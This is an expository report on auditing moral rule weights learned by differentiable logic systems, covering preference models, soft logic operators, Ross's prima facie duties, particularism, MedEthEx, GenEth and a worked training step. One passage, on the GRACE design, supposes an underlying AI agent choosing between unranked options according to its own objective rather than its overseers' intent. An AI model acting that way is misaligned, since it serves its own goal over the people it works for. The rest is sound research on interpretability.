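# Can Moral Rule Weights Learned by Differentiable Logic Be Audited?

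## Learned rule weights, learned preferences and what an audit must establish

A differentiable logic learner is a machine-learning system that learns rules, or numerical weights on rules, by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters in small steps to reduce error. Standard logic allows only true and false, so the learner uses a continuous scale between them to make small steps possible. Training produces a set of rules in something close to plain language, each with a number attached.

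If an AI system used weighted rules to choose between honesty and kindness, people could look up which considerations count and how heavily. The preference model, the usual tool for teaching a language model what people want, instead gives each answer a single score. However, nearly all the experiments on logic learners concern non-moral tasks such as reading game boards or detecting fatigue, so most claims about learned moral weights are extrapolations.

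### How a preference model learns its score

Engineers start by collecting comparisons. A person sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. To turn the picks into scores, most preference models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also underlies chess ratings. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item *i* has a hidden positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability

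$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ lets the score $r_i$ take any value, and the formula becomes

$$P(i > j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In practice, the scorer is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. Training minimises −log σ(chosen score − rejected score) over all the comparisons. If the chosen answer scores 0.5 above the rejected one, the model assigns the human's choice a probability of 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Widening the gap to 2 cuts the loss to 0.13.

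Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's engineers had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the scores until the answers written by their human labellers averaged zero.

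Raters' reasons are lost at the first step, because a comparison records only which answer won. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the training objective has no term for which qualities determined the choice or how much each counted. If the accurate answers in a dataset also tend to be short, a model that rewards brevity will fit about as well as one that rewards accuracy. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that this problem can persist however much data is collected. Different combinations of what raters value, what they notice and what they fall back on by default can produce exactly the same choices, so comparisons cannot distinguish them without further assumptions. For instance, choices driven by a habit of favouring familiar formats can fit a Bradley–Terry score perfectly.

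Some patterns of choice don't fit any score. Bradley–Terry requires log odds to add up, so if they are 0.3 for A over B and 0.2 for B over C, they must be 0.5 for A over C. They generally don't add up when raters attend to different things in different pairs. Training still returns a score, but it only approximates the raters' choices and can reverse the ranking they would give on reflection.

A score can still be investigated, but somebody has to suspect a reason before testing for it, or else search very widely. OpenAI ran into this problem when its GPT-5 models began to fill their metaphors with goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The first check included goblins because a safety researcher had come across a few and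 asked for them to be added. The reward may not have been a Bradley–Terry model, but like one, it produced a score without giving reasons for it.

Other researchers have made the search more systematic. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for a preference model's choices and filters them with counterfactual tests. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six suspect tendencies in one model, including a preference for redundant elaboration and prestigious language. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open models to score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 words and word fragments, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Scores differed widely between models with similar training, and references to certain identity groups received systematically low scores, a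 pattern that the score of an ordinary answer would not have revealed.

### Predicates, rules, weights and soft truth values

*Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler and colleagues, 2015) defines most of the terms for a language in which programmers write weighted rules about people, documents and other things. A predicate is a named property or relation, such as "is a friend of" or "breaks a confidence". Applying a predicate to a particular case produces a statement, which gets a soft truth value, a number from 0 to 1 in place of true or false. If "these two people are friends" has the value 0.7, its negation has the value 0.3.

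Bach and colleagues allow a value such as 0.7 to be a degree of belief, a ranking or a naturally continuous quantity, depending on the application. The difference is large for "prevents harm", since 0.7 might mean that disclosure will probably prevent the harm, or that it will certainly prevent most of it.

A rule connects predicates to a conclusion, and its weight is a learned number for how much the rule counts. The weight's exact meaning depends on the formalism. In probabilistic soft logic it scales the penalty for violating the rule, whereas in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) the final weights are the logical formula. In the simplest reading, which is enough for a first example, each weight adds to or subtracts from the log odds of a decision.

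### An assistant with a secret

Suppose an AI assistant has learned something in confidence and must decide whether to disclose it. It has two rules. "Prevents harm" favours disclosure with weight 2.0, and "breaks a confidence" opposes it with weight 1.5. (The numbers are invented.) With *h* and *c* as the soft truth values of the two predicates,

$$P(\text{disclose}) = \sigma(2.0\,h - 1.5\,c).$$

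When both predicates are fully true, this is σ(0.5) = 0.62. A preference model that scores disclosure 0.5 above silence also gives 0.62. Someone reading that model's score sees a mild lean towards disclosure but cannot tell whether two strong considerations nearly cancelled or one weak consideration was unopposed.

The two weights settle that. They also show how the two rules trade off. With a confidence fully at stake, the assistant leans towards disclosure only if "prevents harm" has a truth value above 0.75, because 2.0 × 0.75 = 1.5. The weights can also be used to predict what happens when the case changes. The table compares the assistant with two others that have different weights but the same value of 0.62.

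| Weights (harm, confidence) | Both fully true | Only "prevents harm" true | Only "breaks a confidence" true | Confidence fully true, harm at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 20 and 19.5 | 0.62 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 | 0.18 |

The assistant in the middle row ignores confidences. The one in the bottom row gives them so much weight that a small doubt about the harm is enough to keep it silent. Anyone who objects to either policy can see which number to dispute.

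Learners with roughly this structure have been built. *A Neuro-Symbolic System for Interpretable Multimodal Physiological Signals Integration* (2026) describes a fatigue detector that turns bodily signals into named concepts and applies rules with learned weights to them. Another learned layer then recombines the rule outputs before the result passes through a sigmoid. A reader who looked only at the rule weights could therefore misjudge how much a rule matters, or even whether it raises or lowers the output.

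The preference models that Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) present in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* are closer to the moral case. They keep the Bradley–Terry formula but build the score as a weighted sum of ten named concepts, including honesty, safety and verbosity. The weights depend on the prompt, so there is no single list to inspect, and an auditor would have to check how much honesty counts in each kind of conversation.

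### Five questions for an audit

Everything in the disclosure example followed from taking the weights at face value. An audit checks whether a reader may do so, and it has to answer five questions:

1. Do the readable rules compute the decisions that the system actually makes?
2. Would the same data yield the same weights again?
3. Does each predicate pick out what its name describes?
4. Do the rules hold on new cases?
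5. Do the weights express the norms that the people responsible intend?

Rounding can break faithfulness, the match between rules and decisions. Suppose a designer simplifies a rule set by rounding every truth value to true or false. In a case where "prevents harm" has a value of 0.7 and a confidence is fully at stake, the soft system computes 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1 and leans towards silence, while the rounded version treats 0.7 as 1 and discloses. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) reports a similar gap in a comparison of several rule learners on a non-moral task with three-by-three game boards, where DLN broke down once its soft rules were made discrete. The failure is avoidable, since the paper's own method kept its readable rules close to the trained model.

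Repeating the training instead tests what statisticians call identifiability, which is whether the data determine a single set of weights. If every training case involves both a preventable harm and a confidence, with both predicates fully true, the data determine only the difference between the two weights. All three rows of the table then fit the data equally well, and which one training produces depends on the initial weights.

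Preference models can inherit value biases from the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained pairs of preference models on identical comparisons with identical settings, starting one from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. The Llama version gave relatively higher ranks to words of agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and the Gemma version to words of communion, such as "love" and "family". In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early and then stopped closing. Training on more than about 100,000 comparisons reduced it considerably for this pair of models, but not for a third family, Qwen. The experiment changed the starting model and involved no logical rules, so it does not show that rule weights would drift in the same way, but it is a reason to take that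 possibility seriously for any logic learner that gets its truth values from a language model.

A person chooses a predicate's name, and nothing in the arithmetic ensures that the predicate measures what the name describes. A predicate named "Breaks a confidence" might actually respond to the word "secret", which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, make the general point that an explanation can be faithful to the explicit symbolic computation without explaining how the neural part produced its symbols. Accuracy on the final decision is also a poor guide to whether predicates match their names. When Laguna and colleagues compared ways of choosing which concept labels to acquire, the resulting models predicted preferences about equally well but differed in how well their concepts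 matched the labels.

Learned weights may not suit new kinds of cases. An assistant that learned from quarrels among friends may later handle a patient's diagnosis or an employer's files. Marra and colleagues cite encouraging results in which systems with explicit rules handled longer sums, or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, than they were trained on. But addition follows the same rules however long the numbers are, whereas the duty to keep a confidence may weigh more for a doctor than for a friend. If so, a weight that fitted the training cases perfectly would be wrong in the clinic.

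An audit must also check the norms, because learned weights summarise what raters chose, which is not always what the people in charge would endorse. Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A learner that put a negative weight on refusing would have captured those votes correctly. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance, so in this case the problem was in the data.

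A system can pass one of these tests and fail another because each compares different things. Faithfulness tests compare the rules with the decisions, and repeated training compares one run with another. Neither checks what a predicate responds to in the world. If the assistant's "breaks a confidence" predicate responds to the word "secret", its rules may still reproduce every decision exactly, and thirty training runs may all return a weight of 1.5, since the word is easy to detect and marks every confidence in the data. But the predicate fails when somebody confides without using the word. Conversely, if two predicates always occur together, the weights can differ on every run even though people have labelled both predicates correctly by hand.

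The questions are still not wholly independent, and the answer to the one about norms depends most on the others. If an ethics committee approves a weight of 1.5 for breaking a confidence, but the predicate only detects a word, the committee has approved a weight for the presence of that word. If the same data could as easily have produced a weight of 19.5, the approval covers one training run and may not hold for the next.

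## Choosing the moral considerations and how they combine

The assistant in the disclosure example weighs two considerations because a designer gave it two predicates. If no predicate records whether the person who confided has since agreed to disclosure, training cannot give that fact its own weight, and its effect will change the weights of predicates that tend to occur alongside it. Designers therefore make moral decisions before any learning starts about which considerations to include and what happens when they conflict.

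### Ross's duties

The usual model for weighted moral rules is a theory that the British philosopher W. D. Ross published in 1930. Ross rejected theories that rest on a single principle, such as maximising happiness, because obligations often conflict. He instead listed several *prima facie* duties, each of which a person should fulfil unless a stronger one overrides it. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) lists them as fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making amends), gratitude (returning favours), justice (treating people as they deserve), beneficence (doing as much good as possible), non-maleficence (causing as little harm as possible) and self-improvement.

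A duty that is outweighed still affects the result. In the disclosure example, the broken confidence lowers the probability of disclosure from 0.88 to 0.62, even though preventing harm outweighs it.

Ross gave his duties no numerical weights, so people have to rely on intuition when duties conflict. Anderson and colleagues object that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing by declaring the convenient duty to be the stronger one. A single fixed, learned weight removes that freedom, but it adds an assumption to Ross's list, which settles only whether each duty counts for or against an act. The added assumption is that a duty counts by the same amount in every case.

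The considerations on the list also need clear definitions, because the same name can cover different duties. Ross's duty of non-maleficence concerns harm that a person causes, and it is stronger than beneficence, which is why killing one person to save five seems wrong. In Anderson and colleagues' medical system, non-maleficence also covers harm that a doctor fails to prevent. The assistant's "prevents harm" would therefore be beneficence under Ross's definition and non-maleficence under theirs, and the two definitions call for different weights.

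*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed agent may eventually have just one duty, to bring about a good enough level of expected welfare, rather than a list of duties. Anderson and colleagues had earlier written a single-principle program, Jeremy, which multiplies each person's likely pleasure or displeasure (from −2 to 2) by its likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2) and adds up the results. They moved on to several duties because most ethicists think the principle behind Jeremy permits violations of individual rights. A single duty would also leave an auditor no weights to inspect, since all the moral content would be in the estimates of welfare.

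Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, describe a more general model that covers both approaches. A reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. Each reason has a weight, and the heavier side wins. A utilitarian can use the same model as Ross but count only facts about consequences as reasons. On this view, rival moral theories disagree mainly about which facts are reasons, so a designer who draws up a list of predicates has already made much of the choice between them.

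### Four ways to combine the same considerations

Adding up weights is only one way to settle a conflict. The table applies four methods to the disclosure example, with a confidence fully at stake in every row. The weighted sum keeps the weights 2.0 and 1.5 and adds a third predicate, "an affected person has asked directly", which favours disclosure with weight 0.5. The strict priority order puts preventing any harm before keeping any confidence. The rule with exceptions is to keep confidences unless "prevents harm" reaches 0.8 or the person who confided has agreed to disclosure. The absolute prohibition is never to break a confidence.

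| Case | Weighted sum | Priority: harm first | Rule with exceptions | Absolute prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm (1.0) | Disclose (+0.5) | Disclose | Disclose | Stay silent |
| Slight harm (0.2) | Stay silent (−1.1) | Disclose | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Moderate harm (0.6), and an affected person has asked | Disclose (+0.2) | Disclose | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Slight harm (0.2), and the person who confided has agreed | Stay silent (−1.1) | Disclose | Disclose | Stay silent |

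When the harm is moderate, the direct question tips the weighted sum towards disclosure. It doesn't change the results of the other three methods, because only a sum lets lesser reasons add up. Whether they should add up is a moral question. Someone who thinks no number of small reasons justifies betraying a secret will want a different method, whatever the weights.

The last row shows a weakness of the sum. Agreeing to disclosure removes a reason for keeping quiet, but it is hardly a reason to tell anybody anything. If a designer added "has agreed to disclosure" as another predicate with a positive weight, it would push the assistant towards passing on information that was never secret and that nobody needs.

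A weighted sum can imitate a strict priority order if every predicate is either true or false. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the top consideration always outweighs the other two combined, since 4 is more than 2 + 1. This no longer holds with soft truth values, because a top consideration with a truth value of 0.1 contributes only 0.4, while the lowest contributes 1 when it is fully true. An absolute prohibition would need an infinite weight, and then a truth value of 0.01 for "breaks a confidence" would be enough to stop the assistant from answering. The designer would have to add a threshold below which the prohibition does not apply, and that threshold would also need to be audited.

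*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) applies a priority order to a very similar problem. GRACE is a design that puts moral reasoning in a separate module around an AI agent. Its rules are defaults, so each holds unless a higher-ranking rule conflicts with it. In the paper's example, an AI therapist starts with a rule to protect sensitive data and a higher-ranking rule to follow the patient's stated wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Only the privacy rule applies, so the system protects the patient's location and takes no other action. An overseer replies that it should have reported the foreseeable harm, and the system adds a rule to do so, ranked above the privacy rule.

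The patient then sends the same message with a plea not to intervene. Reporting now conflicts with following the patient's wish, and nobody has ranked those two rules. The moral module passes both options on as permissible, and the underlying agent picks one, perhaps the one that better serves its own objective. An auditor could find this gap by reading the ranking, but would have to study the agent to learn how it chooses.

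Jahn and colleagues have yet to evaluate the full design. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a prototype of the idea, a simulated agent that delivers parcels across a bridge. The agent can learn from case-by-case feedback that a person in the water is a reason for a rescue, and which duty takes priority if the rescue means pushing somebody else off the bridge. A rule-based program gave the feedback in place of a human judge, so the experiments tested whether the agent could learn a consistent set of priorities but didn't test whether people would supply one.

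Rankings like these are easy to read, but Alcaraz and colleagues object that they offer no natural way to add up reasons, so two lower-ranked reasons can never together outweigh a higher-ranked one.

### The particularist objection

Every method so far assumes that a consideration counts in the same direction wherever it appears. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies this in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), a leading statement of moral particularism. He holds that reasons are holistic, meaning that what favours an action in one context may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the action. The opposite view, atomism, is that a reason has the same direction and force in every context.

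Suppose an adult who has been hurting a child makes the child promise to keep it secret, and the child accidentally tells the assistant. If the assistant then tells anyone, "breaks a confidence" is true. But the demand for secrecy is part of the abuse, and if anything it gives the assistant more reason to speak up, so a weight of −1.5 has the wrong sign here. More data would not fix this, because no single weight is right for both this secret and an ordinary one. A learner trained on both kinds will settle on a weight in between.

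If Dancy is right about most considerations, a short list of fixed weights describes morality wrongly, even if it fits the training cases well. Designers can respond in several ways, but each makes the model somewhat harder to read.

One is to add **interaction rules**, which apply only when two or more predicates are true together. If *a* stands for "the secrecy protects an abuser", the score becomes

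$$2.0\,h - 1.5\,c + 2.5\,c\,a.$$

In the abuse case, the confidence now contributes −1.5 + 2.5 = +1.0, which favours disclosure. An auditor can no longer read the effect of a confidence from the −1.5 alone. Ten predicates have 45 possible pairs and 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, so the auditor needs some assurance that most of the weights on these combinations are zero.

**Conditional weights** change with the situation, as in the preference models of Laguna and colleagues. This added flexibility accommodates Dancy's view almost completely, but it moves the moral judgement into whatever computes the weights. If that is a neural network, the auditor again has to test an opaque system, though one with more informative outputs than a single score.

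The third reply is to give each reason a default weight and list the **exceptions**. Alcaraz and colleagues take this route. In their model an *undercutter* cancels a reason, an *attenuator* weakens it and an *amplifier* strengthens it, and these can in turn have undercutters and modifiers of their own. They compare four formulas for a reason's final weight. The additive one is

$$f = u \cdot \max\left(0,\; w + \sum \text{amplifiers} - \sum \text{attenuators}\right),$$

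where *w* is the default weight and *u* is 0 if an undercutter is active and 1 otherwise. The multiplicative one is

$$f = u \cdot w \cdot \frac{\prod (1 + \text{amplifier})}{\prod (1 + \text{attenuator})}.$$

Suppose the secret is already half public, which attenuates "breaks a confidence" by 1.2. The additive formula cuts the weight from 1.5 to 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, and the multiplicative formula cuts it to 1.5 / (1 + 1.2) = 0.68. If the only reason for disclosure is a direct question with weight 0.5, the assistant discloses under the additive formula and stays silent under the multiplicative one. The default weights are the same in both cases, so an auditor would learn very little from them without the formula.

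None of the four formulas can make a weight negative. To handle the abuse case, a designer has to undercut the ordinary reason for silence and add a separate reason for disclosure. That takes more rules, but a reader can see exactly where the reversal happens, so it seems better to me than letting a weight change sign unnoticed.

A designer can also build the exception into the predicate, such as by replacing "breaks a confidence" with "breaks a confidence that someone was entitled to". The new predicate plausibly counts against disclosure in every case, so a fixed weight is suitable. But whoever labels the cases must now decide who was entitled to secrecy, and an auditor can't tell from the weight how they decided.

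### Rules learned from ethicists' verdicts

Anderson and colleagues' MedEthEx is an early system that learned from cases how duties combine. It covers one dilemma, in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores each option on non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, using whole numbers from −2 to 2. That allows 18 cases, and the system trained on four of them. The table shows how far each duty favours one option over the other.

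| Refused treatment | Non-maleficence, for trying again | Beneficence, for trying again | Autonomy, for accepting | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | 4 | 4 | 3 | Accept |
| Relief of viral symptoms, because of a false rumour | 0 | 2 | 2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy, in denial about having cancer | 2 | 2 | 2 | Try again |
| Simple facial surgery, apparently out of depression | 0 | 4 | 2 | Try again |

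MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules covering all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. The incorrect examples were the same four cases with the verdicts reversed. The resulting principle is to challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow any harm or forgo a large benefit.

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, a 2020 survey by Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, differs in describing the system as choosing the action with the largest weighted sum. The 2006 paper rejects that method as not expressive enough, and the four cases support this because no set of weights fits them all. Let the weights be *n*, *b* and *a*, in the order of the columns. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*) and the chemotherapy case requires *n* + *b* > *a*, so *a* must be negative. But the other two cases require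 *b* < *a* < 2*b*, so *a* must be positive.

The problem is the autonomy scale, though, not addition itself. The scale gives a fully autonomous refusal 3 points and a doubtful one 2, while the ethicists evidently saw a much larger difference. If the two kinds of refusal are separate predicates with weights of 13 and 3, and each point of non-maleficence counts 2 and each point of beneficence 1, a weighted sum reproduces the learned principle in all 18 cases. Whether simple weights could express the ethicists' judgements therefore depended on how the designers defined the predicates.

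*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other dilemmas and made choosing the considerations part of the learning. An ethicist enters cases one at a time. If two cases have the same feature values but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must add a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale for an existing one. This procedure is useful for anyone choosing predicates, but it can reveal a missing consideration only after someone enters two cases whose verdicts differ because of it.

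From six cases about when a car should take control from its driver, GenEth learned a principle with five conditions, any of which makes one action preferable to another. One condition is that the action keeps the car in its lane better, and another is that it prevents imminent harm better. So if the car must leave its lane to avoid hitting somebody, the principle makes staying and swerving each preferable to the other. A reader can find this contradiction in minutes without running any tests, which is the main attraction of explicit rules. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and expect further cases to refine the principle.

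Five ethicists answered 28 questions from four domains to test GenEth, and they agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers (88%). One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers (85%). Because 60% of the questions were also training cases, the result is better evidence of whether other ethicists accept the original verdicts than of how the principles handle new cases.

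### Weights estimated from cases

Alcaraz and colleagues estimated numerical weights rather than logical conditions. They generated random graphs of reasons, undercutters and modifiers, computed which actions were permissible, and hid the weights. A genetic algorithm then tried to recover suitable weights from 200 cases. In each of 100 generations, it scored ten candidate sets of weights by how many verdicts each got right, recombined the better sets and made random changes.

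With 50 considerations, the recovered weights gave the right verdict in about 90% of 300 new cases, and with 100 considerations in well over 80%. Accuracy stayed above 90% even when the researchers gave each training case a 40% chance of having its verdict replaced at random. Weights fitted with one formula to cases generated by another still gave the right verdict 92% to 96% of the time.

That robustness looks less reassuring because even without training, with every consideration given the same weight of 2.5, the verdicts were right in 62% to 73% of cases, depending on the formula. Learning the weights added only 22 to 28 percentage points. The rest of the accuracy came from the graph, which the algorithm received ready-made. The experiments also scored only the verdicts, not the weights, so they don't show whether the algorithm found the original weights or others that worked. The cases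 were synthetic, and no person judged any of them.

*Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024) used real people's judgements of 148 short scenarios about breaking rules, such as skipping the queue for a toilet because one is about to be sick. Many people judged each scenario, and the models predicted the share who found the action acceptable. The language model GPT-4 read each scenario and assigned a value to each feature. Linear regression then fitted a weight to each feature, separately for queues, property damage and a rule against jumping into a pool. In one version GPT-4 also chose the features, and in another they came from earlier psychology experiments.

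For some scenarios the researchers used a formula from psychology in place of the regression. In the property scenarios, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage a neighbour's house, and the predicted probability that people accept the deed is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\text{offer} - \beta\,\cdot\,\text{cost of repair})}}.$$

Here β and γ are easier to interpret than most learned moral weights. β is the exchange rate between the money offered and the damage done, and γ sets how sharply opinion shifts as the balance between them changes.

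The readable models and GPT-4 alone each predicted the majority verdict about 84% of the time. The readable models were much more accurate at predicting the share of people who approved, with an average error of 0.10 against GPT-4's 0.29. This comparison probably overstates their accuracy, since they were fitted to human judgements and the paper mentions no separate test cases for the regressions. On other scenarios, about overfishing, GPT-4 alone was right half the time, while combining its estimates with a formula from psychology gave the correct verdict every time.

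In the fishing scenarios, GPT-4 estimated the consequences more accurately than people did, which made its predictions of their moral judgements worse. The formula had been developed around people, who apparently judge by their own skewed estimates. A learned weight that suits one source of feature values may therefore be wrong when reused with a more accurate source.

### When a weight records something else

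*Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) describes a system that learns weighted social norms from demonstrations. The system compares an agent's preferred actions with an expert's actions, and uses inductive logic programming to infer rules that would explain the difference. A neural network then learns to act, with a penalty for each rule it breaks.

Their companion paper, *Symplex* (2025), describes a system in a traffic simulator that first learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on a red light. The researchers then added demonstrations in which drivers left the road to avoid a pothole. The system learned a new rule about the pothole with a larger penalty, and the car drove around it. A strict ban on leaving the road would have left the car stuck. In Deane's doctoral thesis, *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies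 through environmental exploration and expert interaction* (2025), a later version learned rules for the game Pacman and achieved compliance comparable to earlier work that used hand-written rules.

Rules learned later get larger penalties so that they can override earlier ones. This works well for exceptions, which people usually teach after the general rule. But an auditor who took the penalties as a measure of importance would conclude that avoiding potholes matters more than staying on the road, simply because the pothole rule was taught second.

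### Which systems used gradient descent

| System | Source of the considerations | What found the rules or weights | Role of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx, by Anderson and colleagues | Biomedical ethics | Inductive logic programming | None |
| GenEth, by Anderson and Anderson | An ethicist, case by case | Inductive logic programming | None |
| Genetic algorithm of Alcaraz and colleagues | Random graphs | Selection and random changes | None |
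| Moral judgement models of Kwon and colleagues | GPT-4 or psychology experiments | Linear regression or existing formulas | Training GPT-4, which supplied the feature values |
| Traffic norms of Deane and Ray | Predicates describing the road | Inductive logic programming, with penalties set by order | Training the agent to act within the rules |

None of these five systems learned its moral rules by gradient descent. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) instead describes a small neural network with about 104,000 parameters. It predicts with 77% accuracy the choices people made in the Moral Machine, a large survey of dilemmas for self-driving cars. The network has no explicit rules, so the researchers had to probe its internal parts after training to find out what its predictions depended on.

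The rule learners avoided gradients for practical reasons. Inductive logic programming can learn from four cases, which helps because verdicts that ethicists agree on are scarce. The genetic algorithm needs only a count of correct verdicts. Gradient descent cannot use such a count, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves every verdict the same, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

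## Learning the weights by gradient descent

A differentiable logic learner computes AND, OR and NOT with formulas that change gradually, and uses an error measure that falls slightly whenever a prediction improves slightly, so that gradient descent has a slope to follow. With only two rules, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Interpreting the learned weights is harder, because a weight of 1.5 means something different in each of the main families of learners, and one family doesn't allow weights that large.

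### Smooth AND, OR and NOT

Nearly every system computes NOT as 1 − *x*. Systems vary more in how they compute AND, because many formulas match ordinary logic when the inputs are 0 or 1 but give different results in between. *Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) mentions three common ones: the minimum, the product and a formula from Jan Łukasiewicz's logic. The table shows each formula and its matching OR, with results for inputs of 0.7 and 0.6.

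| Version | AND | Result | OR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(*x*, *y*) | 0.60 | max(*x*, *y*) | 0.70 |
| Product | *xy* | 0.42 | *x* + *y* − *xy* | 0.88 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) | 0.30 | min(1, *x* + *y*) | 1.00 |

Suppose the assistant may disclose a secret only if disclosure prevents harm (0.7) and the listener is entitled to know (0.6), and it acts on any conclusion above 0.5. The minimum gives 0.6, so the assistant discloses the secret, but with either of the other two formulas it stays silent. The rule and the facts are the same in all three cases, so an auditor needs to know which formula was used as well as the rule.

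Designers choose operators mostly for their gradients. The minimum depends only on the smaller input, so training cannot adjust the other one. The product responds to both inputs but shrinks quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions that are each 0.8 true give a product of 0.11, and the gradients shrink with it. The Łukasiewicz AND is flat at zero whenever two inputs add up to less than 1, so training that starts there gets no gradient.

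Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026), in *ANDRE*, a paper on a rule learner of that name, use a weighted average that favours the smallest input:

$$\text{AND}(x_1,\dots,x_m) = \sum_i \frac{e^{-\beta x_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta x_j}}\, x_i.$$

With their setting of β = 20, inputs of 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.61, which is close to the minimum but responds to both. On synthetic tasks, replacing these operators with products cut average test accuracy from 0.92 to 0.76. (None of these operators covers "must" or "may", which need differentiable modal logic.)

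### Chaining rules together

The conclusion of one rule is often a condition of another. Forward chaining handles this by applying every rule to the known facts, adding the conclusions to the facts and repeating. Suppose that under one rule, something is a confidence if the speaker said it in private and asked for silence. Under a second rule, telling an outsider breaks a confidence. If "said in private" has a truth value of 0.9 and "asked for silence" has a value of 0.8, multiplying them in the first step gives "is a confidence" a value of 0.72, which the second rule can use in the next step.

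At each step, the system merges the new conclusion with the old value. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, first kept the larger of the two, but this hampered the flow of gradients, so they switched to the product version of OR, *a* + *b* − *ab*. When the facts are soft, with values between 0 and 1, reapplying a rule then raises the value of its conclusion. The first rule applies again at the second step, and merging 0.72 with 0.72 gives 0.92. After a third step the value is 0.98, without any new evidence that the matter was confidential.

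Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk (2022), in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space*, went back to keeping the larger value. They ran 25 inference steps and found that products made the gradients vanishingly small over many steps. Keeping the larger value would also leave the confidence at 0.72. So a truth value in a trained system may partly reflect the number of inference steps, a setting unrelated to secrets.

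### One training step by hand

The disclosure example has no chains, so its prediction is simply σ(2.0*h* − 1.5*c*), or 0.62 when both predicates are fully true. Suppose a rater labels this case "do not disclose". Training on it takes four operations:

1. **Measure the error.** The usual loss is cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's answer. The model gave silence 0.38, so the loss is 0.97.
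2. **Find the slopes.** Writing *p* for the predicted probability of disclosure and *y* for the label (1 for disclosure, 0 for silence), the slopes of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_h} = (p-y)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = -(p-y)\,c.$$

   These come to +0.62 for the harm weight and −0.62 for the confidence weight.

3. **Move the weights.** Each weight moves against its slope by a small fraction, called the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the harm weight falls from 2.0 to 1.94 and the confidence weight rises from 1.5 to 1.56.
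4. **Predict again.** The new probability of disclosure is σ(1.94 − 1.56) = 0.59, and the loss is down to 0.90.

After five such steps on the same case, the weights are about 1.72 and 1.78, and the assistant leans towards silence. Both weights moved by the same amount because both predicates were fully true. The rater may have thought that the harm was overrated or that the confidence was underrated, but the label is the same either way, so gradient descent adjusts both weights. If "prevents harm" had been only half true, its weight would have moved half as far as the other one. A weight does not move when its predicate is false.

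The size of the weights depends on how much raters disagree. If 62% of raters chose disclosure here and 38% chose silence, the average slope at weights of 2.0 and 1.5 would be almost zero, and training would leave them there. If some set of weights gets every training verdict right, doubling those weights always lowers the loss, so they keep growing until training stops or a penalty on large weights limits them. An auditor who finds weights of 20 and 19.5 may be looking at a very strict assistant or at one that trained for a long time on unanimous labels.

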